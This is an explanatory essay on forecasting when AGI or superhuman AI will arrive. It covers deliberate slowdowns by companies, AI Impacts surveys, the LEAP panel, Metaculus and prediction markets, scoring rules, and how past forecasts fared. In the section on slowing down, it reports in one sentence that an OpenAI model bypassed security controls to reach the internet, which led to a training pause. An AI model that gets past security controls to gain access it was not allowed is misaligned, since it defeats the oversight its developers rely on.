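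Gary Marcus has disputed claims of both continued progress and parity. In a November 2024 Hürriyet Daily News report, *Is artificial intelligence’s meteoric rise beginning to slow?*, he called the idea that language models would become AGI through continued scaling "just a fantasy". The report described signs of a plateau, but progress then accelerated with reasoning models. Many of those gains came from new training methods, so they don't show that larger models and more text would have been enough.

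Marcus's objection about unreliability has held up better. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% it succeeds about 90% of the time, so the problem could shrink quickly if error rates fell. The calculation from OpenAI's workplace data gives his objection some support, since the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time barely changed between March and October 2026.

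*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mainly disputes how quickly AI will affect society. They expect regulation, liability and the slow reorganisation of companies to delay the effects of even very capable systems, as happened with earlier technologies. Sarma and colleagues cite research in Denmark that found minimal effects on the economy through early 2024. They also cite a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools while believing they were 20% faster.

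Both studies are too old to be much evidence about the systems of late 2026. The argument also applies less to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive on schedule even if the wider economy had changed little. But slow adoption elsewhere could slow AI progress too, because it would limit the revenue that companies need to pay for 3.6-fold growth in spending.

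None of these four objections is mainly about whether machines that match people will go on to exceed them. Sarma and colleagues describe a separate view that a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates research and superintelligence, because hardware, data or theory would still improve slowly. Machines may exceed people sooner in mathematics. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 one of Anthropic's mathematicians claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. If other mathematicians confirm the proof, it will be strong evidence of superhuman ability in mathematics, but not of much about law or nursing.

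### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments can also choose to slow AI even when money, chips and ideas are plentiful. Forecasters need to consider this possibility separately, because measuring a trend doesn't show what people will decide.

Several companies slowed down in 2026. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It restarted that run on 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed security controls to reach the internet. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said it lost ground to competitors because of the pause.

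On 30 November Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

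Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a fuller Chinese version of the article, reports that Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, initially about 60 to 90 days. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies could raise the limit as their safeguards improved.

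These measures would have very different effects on a forecast. The table starts from the 910 days that a 16-hour horizon would need to reach a working year if it doubled every 131 days. It assumes that a new frontier model comes out every 90 days and that every company complies fully.

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| One postponement of six weeks | At most 42 days |
| A 14-day wait after each model | At most about 140 days |
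| A 90-day wait after each model | At most about 900 days |
| A cap below the forecast capability | As long as the cap remains |

The actual delays would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait. They would be shorter still if some companies did not take part. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a pause by one may only change which company is first.

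Calls for restraint have powerful opponents. Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants companies to develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). His company sells the chips, so a slowdown would probably reduce its orders. UA.News describes President Trump as sceptical of calls to slow down. It adds that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors, and that companies might break competition law if they agreed among themselves to slow down. In September, *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported fears that the chance to regulate AI was disappearing as the midterm elections approached.

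Investors may make restraint easier. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, and Világgazdaság points out that slower development could make the company more profitable. Financial pressure and safety concerns may therefore lead to the same decision, and outsiders will find it hard to tell how much each contributed.

Many published dates, including those of the AI Futures Project, assume that none of this happens. Extrapolating METR's trend also makes no allowance for new restrictions. To turn such a date into a prediction, a forecaster has to account for the probability of a slowdown and its likely effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 40%. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 44%, compared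 with 60% if a slowdown is ruled out.

The chance of a slowdown also depends on how fast AI is improving. Amodei published his November essay less than four weeks after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If alarming results make companies and governments more willing to intervene, a slowdown is most likely in the cases where the superhuman AI researcher would otherwise have arrived earliest. The forecaster in the example should then use a figure above 40% for those cases, which further lowers the probability of arrival by the end of 2027.

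## Collecting judgments from experts, forecasters and markets

Forecasters have to judge the chance of a deliberate slowdown, the time horizon that counts as human level and the weight each biological anchor deserves, because none of these can be derived from trends. Many of the best-known dates for AGI are based entirely on judgment. Surveys, panels, forecasting sites and markets collect many people's judgments and reduce them to a year. The result depends heavily on who answers and how the organisers phrase the question.

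### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times, with almost the same questions each time. Respondents answered the latest survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table shows the year in which the combined answers give each event a 50% chance.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
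|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news account of the 2024 round, explains where its sample came from. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues for AI research. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake. (Portfolio gives the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, a year earlier than AI Impacts does.)

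The median date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years in the 2023 round and by another five in the next. The obvious explanation for the larger shift is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. But AI Impacts also surveyed researchers from six venues in 2023, up from two, so part of the shift could come from asking different people. The move from 2047 to 2042 is easier to interpret because both rounds used the same six venues, though a smaller share of researchers replied to the later one.

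Portfolio points out that the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop come from the passage of time, and the other 19 from a change of opinion. The respondents had seen none of the models released in 2025 or 2026, so their forecast of 2042 may be a poor guide to what they would say now.

### From individual answers to one date

AI Impacts randomly gives each respondent one of two forms of the question. In the fixed-probability form, respondents estimate the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. In the fixed-year form, they estimate the chance of HLMI within each of three periods. Either way, each respondent provides three points on a curve of rising probability.

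AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) turns these points into a date by fitting a gamma distribution to each of the 1,714 answers about HLMI. A gamma distribution is a flexible curve that starts at zero and can put most of its probability on early or late dates. The survey then averages the curves year by year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

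The date when the average probability reaches 50% can differ from the median respondent's date. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 90%, a 50% and a 1% chance of arriving by 2040. The middle researcher's date is 2040, but the average probability by then is only 47%, so the combined date is later. In the 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years away, while the combined curve reached 50% after 122 years. Some of that difference may come from people who answered the fixed-year form.

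Tom Adamczewski warned in a 2024 analysis for AI Impacts that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls. Three points don't determine a curve. Someone who gives 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090 has not said whether the chance by 2035 is 18% or 28%, so the figure for 2035 depends on the choice of a gamma curve. A gamma curve also eventually rises to 100%, so it can't represent the view that nobody may ever build HLMI.

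### The same event in different words

The two forms of the question produce different curves, though they should produce the same one. In the 2016 round, AI Impacts found that people asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median of 40 years, while people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. If the chance is the same every year, 30% within 40 years means 50% after about 78 years, so the change in wording nearly doubles the forecast time to a 50% chance.

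One plausible reason is that asking for a year leads respondents to imagine the event happening, while asking for a probability leaves them room to doubt that it will. AI Impacts combines the answers to both forms, which gives a date between those the two forms produce separately. This is a sensible compromise, but we can't tell from it which form comes closer to what researchers believe, or whether they had a settled belief before anyone asked.

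Whether the question asks about tasks or occupations matters even more. In the 2024 round, this choice still shifted the forecast date by 56 years, down from 69 the year before.

A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues found that the way a question was presented greatly changed estimates of the chance of human extinction. Some respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. In the *FAQ* on its survey methods, AI Impacts says it doubts that the effect would appear widely and that, to its knowledge, nobody has repeated the result. If the effect is real, it would matter most for small probabilities, such as the chance of HLMI within two years.

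### Researchers on what follows parity

The 2016 round also covered the overtaking claim. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. When asked whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, 29% thought it likely or quite likely and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. So most of these researchers expected machines to transform technology after matching people, but probably over decades.

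More recent interviews suggest greater concern, though among a very different group. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that AI could improve itself recursively but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. A sample of 25 prominent people can't show that the profession has changed its mind since 2016.

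### The nine in ten who did not reply

Only 10% of the invited researchers responded, so the result could differ from the view of the whole group. The combined curve is an average, so if those who didn't reply would have given HLMI a 35% chance by 2042 instead of 50%, the figure for everyone invited would be 36.5% (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 35).

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply have different views from those who don't. AI Impacts tries to prevent this by writing to every author it can reach, paying respondents $50 and sending many reminders. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people could have joined or stayed away because of their opinions on catastrophic risk. On average, 96% of the respondents who saw a question answered it. The lowest rate was 90%, for the question of how many years it would take to automate the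 job of AI researcher.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the survey's connection to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Researchers who share that concern might be more willing to take part. AI Impacts answers that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% both among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines and among everyone else. In 2022 it also varied the names and logos on its invitations, including those of organisations known for their concern about AI, and saw no systematic effect on who replied, though it admits that this was not a careful experiment.

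This is a good defence of the figures on extinction, but a weaker one of the dates, which other evidence suggests may be too late. In 2023, people who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier. According to Portfolio, staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because their employers now publish less at the six venues. If company researchers expect faster progress than academics do, as the interviews by Field and colleagues suggest, including too few of them also makes the survey's dates later.

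A small poll with looser rules produced much earlier dates. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, including papers without peer review. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, says 22.3% thought AGI already existed. Another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so the middle respondent expected it by about 2029.

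The poll took place almost two years after the last AI Impacts round, which could account for part of the difference. Its definition was also much easier to meet, since a system only had to match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. With 103 respondents, the sampling error on the 22.3% is about eight percentage points either way, not counting any bias from who chose to answer. Just over half the respondents (52.4%) thought current methods wouldn't lead to AGI without a fundamental breakthrough.

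### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly instead of drawing a new sample each time. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes computer scientists, economists and technologists, and the institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. Participants also give their reasons, which researchers can rarely examine in depth when they survey thousands of people.

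The range of answers is often more informative than the median. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. Another quarter gave it 30% or less. A median would hide how much these experts disagree about what AI can become.

Answers to LEAP questions about the panel's own future opinions, such as the one on AGI, are easy to misread. On average, experts thought that 23% of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most closely resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario. It corrected the wording after criticism in which the blogger titotal played an important part, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can differ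 widely, because an expert who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The spring 2026 survey, which ran in April and May, asked for the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. On the condition that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' two figures can be combined into a rough unconditional probability:

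0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or a 40% chance by 2050

The panel would therefore reach an unconditional 50% only some time after 2050.

The 40% is only approximate, because each median can come from a different person. The table shows three invented experts.

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 50% | 49% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 8% |
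| Median | 80% | 50% | 49% |

Multiplying the medians in the bottom row gives 40%, but the median of the experts' own forecasts for 2050 is 49%. Other combinations would make the product too high, so the figure can be calculated only from the individual answers.

In a question with a clearer test, the same Forecasting Research Institute survey asked when a model would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon METR had published was 1.5 hours. Before it closed, METR published a horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. One more doubling would reach eight hours, which would happen within months on the recent trend. Experts who still say 2030 must either expect the trend to slow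 sharply or not have looked at it.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus lets anyone enter a forecast and change it at any time. For a question about a date, each participant spreads probability over the possible dates. The site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so the result can respond to news within days. Participants earn points and a public record for assigning high probability to what happened, and some tournaments pay prizes.

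On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. Nine months earlier, the dates had been 17 October 2027 and June 2033. The forecast for the easier milestone had moved ten months later and the forecast for the harder one eight months earlier, so a general change of mood about AI can't explain both shifts. When a milestone is only two years away, its date may depend as much on whether anyone runs the required tests, including an old-fashioned Turing test, as on what the systems can do.

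In a prediction market, participants buy and sell contracts instead of stating probabilities. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If it trades at 30 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to profit by buying, and someone who thinks it is 20% expects to profit by selling. Their trades move the price, which people read as a probability. Confident or wealthy traders influence the price more than cautious ones, which helps only if the confident ones tend to be right.

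This mechanism works poorly for distant events because a bet ties up money until the question is settled. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2040, 14 years from now, and could earn 4% a year on a safe investment, which would turn $1 into $1.73 by then. A contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by that date has an expected payout of 70 cents, so it is worth at most 40 cents to the trader today (0.70 ÷ 1.73). A bet against AGI has an expected payout of 30 cents and is worth at most 17 cents, so the trader would make it only if the contract that pays out on AGI cost at least 83 cents.

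| Time until the contract pays | Highest price at which the trader buys | Lowest price at which the trader bets against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67 cents | 71 cents |
| 14 years | 40 cents | 83 cents |

This trader has no reason to correct a price between 40 and 83 cents, even if they think it is wrong. A market could stay at 45% for years even if every participant believed the probability was 70%. Platforms can narrow the gap by paying interest on the money in open positions. Traders can also sell early if others come to share their view, but their profit then depends on what people will think about AGI next year rather than on AGI itself.

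Manifold's users trade with play money, so they don't have to tie up real money, but they also lose less when they are wrong. Metaculus has a similar weakness. Someone who enters a careless distribution for 2050 won't see the damage to their record for decades, while an hour spent on questions about next month would earn them points and feedback quickly.

Another problem with betting on AGI is that someone who correctly bet on its early arrival would collect their winnings when money might matter much less, or when the platform might no longer exist. Even a confident trader therefore has a reason not to bet.

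Forecasters' records on short-range questions help little in choosing between long-term views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well on that year's questions as people who expected it later. Forecasters who are good at short-range questions might still be the best people to ask about distant ones.

### What each group knows, and what it stands to gain

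Leaders of AI companies have the best information about what will come out in the next year, because they use models that outsiders can't test. They also gain the most from being believed, since a forecast of AGI within a few years helps attract investors and staff. Before an election or a vote on regulation, a company might instead benefit from making AI sound less imminent. Even when leaders aren't being strategic, their views are skewed by selection, because people who thought AGI was a century away were unlikely to found a company to build it. Their public dates can also be targets rather than median forecasts, such as OpenAI's aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

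Researchers understand the methods and can judge whether a technical obstacle is serious. But most who publish at conferences work on one narrow problem and have never had their forecasts scored. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers optimistic about their field. The split between company and university researchers is hard to interpret. Company staff may expect faster progress because they have seen stronger models, because they own shares in their employers, or because people with those expectations chose to work there.

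Economists study how firms adopt new technology, what it costs them and why productivity often takes years to respond, so they are most useful for forecasting deployment and social effects. LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, according to Portfolio. That forecast could be right whether an automated coder arrives in 2027 or 2037, so it is a poor guide to how fast capability is progressing.

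Superforecasters have usually earned the title on questions that resolved within months or a few years, many of them about politics and world events. They have little financial stake in AI, and they are practised at finding base rates and changing their minds in small steps. These habits can fail when a trend moves faster than any comparable case. In spring 2026, however, superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks, so their lack of technical knowledge had not made them especially conservative.

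Members of the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts, as Portfolio reports, and the experts expected much less than the leaders of the top AI companies. Expectations therefore rise with closeness to the technology. People closer to it know more about the systems, but they also have more to gain from particular dates and are subject to stronger selection effects, so the ordering alone does not show how much of the difference is due to knowledge.

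### Language models as respondents

Language models can answer any of these questions in seconds, and polling hundreds of them costs less than surveying people. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question about human extinction or similar disempowerment and averaged five answers from each. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human researchers disagree far more, with 26% of those in the 2024 survey putting the risk at 25% or higher.

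The models' agreement is not a sign of accuracy. The study warns that their answers are not independent and probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. AI Impacts had reported medians of 5% or 10% for this question in 2023, depending on the wording. The models' answers may also reflect how developers trained them to respond to sensitive subjects.

A standard formula shows how little a large number of similar models can add. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average of n models is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

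n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, the 241 models are worth 1.25 independent forecasters. Even with a correlation of only 0.3, they would be worth about three. These estimates are generous because the formula assumes that the models have no shared tendency to err in the same direction.

The study was about risk, but the same difficulty applies to dates. A model's estimate of 2035 for AGI may be a blend of Metaculus, the AI Impacts survey and company leaders' statements, in proportions that nobody can inspect. A forecaster who combines that estimate with those same sources counts them twice.

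Models could contribute more by doing work that people have not done, such as reading thousands of documents for each question or checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent. Testing this requires questions that resolve after the model's training data ends, because otherwise the outcome may be in that data. Such a test takes weeks for questions about next month. Good results would justify using the model for similar questions, but like a superforecaster's record on elections, they would not show an ability to predict when AGI will arrive.

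## Scoring past forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast that puts AGI in 2040, but forecasters have made many smaller or earlier predictions about AI, and enough of the dates have passed to check how accurate the predictions were. This requires a rule for scoring probabilities, because someone who gave an event a 7% chance was not simply wrong if it happened.

### Two scoring rules

Forecasting tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which dates from 1950, according to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024). For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

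Brier score = (p − o)²

Here, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast again scores 0, and worse ones have more negative scores.

| Forecast | Brier, event happened | Brier, event did not happen | Log, event happened | Log, event did not happen |
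|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 | −2.66 | −0.07 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 40% chance, another gave it 7%, and it happened. The 40% forecast was much better, though both forecasters thought the event would probably not happen. Marking each forecast as right or wrong would hide that difference.

Both rules reward people for stating what they believe. If someone believes the probability is p but reports q, their expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. Someone who believes 30% can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 30%, and 0.25 if they report 10% or 50%.

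The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The logarithmic rule is therefore better for comparing forecasts of rare events. However, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later forecast can raise their average.

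Some organisations convert the scores to a scale that is easier to read. On the Brier Index, which the Forecasting Research Institute introduced in March 2026, a perfect forecaster scores 100% and one who always guesses 50% scores 50%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the conversion doesn't change how forecasters rank.

### Why one result settles little

A calibrated forecaster who gives a 7% chance to each of a hundred events should see about seven of them happen, so one such event happening is weak evidence of poor judgment. Three or more happening out of ten would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that is less than 3% if the forecaster is calibrated and the events are independent. But if all ten events depend on whether one new training method works, they will happen together or not at all, and the chance of all ten happening is still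 7%.

Many AI questions are linked in this way. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in one forecasting survey are strongly correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability, so one strong model can beat the forecasts on all of them. Five questions with a correlation of 0.7 provide only about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for polls of language models.

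Small differences in average scores can also be due to chance. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus outscored a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 93.5% of the time.

Much larger samples show more reliably how accurate crowds are in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Crowds that are well calibrated overall may therefore still be poorly calibrated on AI.

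### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of old AI forecasts. It used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with human-like cognitive ability. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% probability, or the median when a source reported several experts' views. When a prediction gave a date only for partial AI or only for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

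The predictions often differed by fifty years or more, but 34 of the 95 (36%) gave a date 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One popular explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant while making it unlikely that anyone will prove them wrong during their career. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since people could also arrive at similar dates honestly.

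Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results. Research on expertise suggests that experts do best on repetitive problems that they can break into parts and get quick feedback on. Someone predicting human-level AI faces a unique event and may never learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish work that mainly takes effort from work that needs a new insight. Managers can often estimate how long a familiar kind of project will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Anyone forecasting from hardware trends therefore has to show that no major insight is missing, and many of the forecasters in the database skipped this step.

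Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor at the magazine *Wired*, proposed it in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. An even spread over the thirty years on either side of the expected death would put 17% in that range, so the data give the law little support.

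Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this came from a spreadsheet mistake. The column used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached their prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. An AI researcher who used a model could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

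Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, and Grace published the results.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The correction doesn't affect the wide disagreement or the test of the Maes-Garreau law, and every group except "others" still favours dates 10 to 25 years ahead. But the study is no longer evidence that expertise makes no difference. The table doesn't show that AGI researchers know more either, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guessed that this kind of selection makes a group's median about two decades earlier.

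Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions had much the same pattern as the rest. This is weaker evidence against the newer predictions than it seems, because only forecasts short enough to have expired by 2012 could be counted as failures. A prediction made in 1985 that AI would arrive in 2085, for example, could not be among them.

Only forecasts whose dates have passed can be scored, so the historical record does not yet test sceptics who named very distant dates. Herbert Simon's claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years had clearly failed by 1985. He had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That happened thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

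Kurzweil's record shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on who assigns it. He reviewed his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. When Armstrong later recruited volunteers to assess the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book, 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Most of those predictions concerned computers and their uses, and his prediction of human-level AI in 2029 is still unresolved.

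### How recent forecasts of benchmarks did

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and related trends. The tournament is a cleaner test because participants gave probabilities in advance on questions with agreed outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. Both groups gave low probabilities to the AI outcomes that occurred.

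| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
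| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the actual results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If all four reflected the same surprise about language models, they should count as roughly one question, and the ratio would be about 2.8. The weight of the evidence lies somewhere between, and the experts' advantage is much less decisive than their better scores on all four questions suggest.

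Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants were too optimistic about green technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. Individual participants failed to beat either a program that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the program that extended the trend.

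An earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt gave a similar result. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, he collected forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. His test and the tournament both included the MATH benchmark, so the two results partly reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress.

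By 2025 at least one group of forecasters had largely caught up. The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

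| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
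| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, and those for Cybench and OSWorld were too low. OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so late respondents had an easier task. The median forecast was too high only for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had limited the scores, but OpenAI's later audit, described above, suggests that such problems could have kept an honest solver from scoring much above 84%.

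Epoch AI considered the low revenue forecast the survey's most striking result. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that doesn't explain the gap between forecast and actual revenue. Respondents often assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even from the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion, tripling would have produced only $19.2 billion.

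The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three related questions are too few to judge skill well.

### LEAP and the questions that resolve early

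The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel was slower to adjust. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

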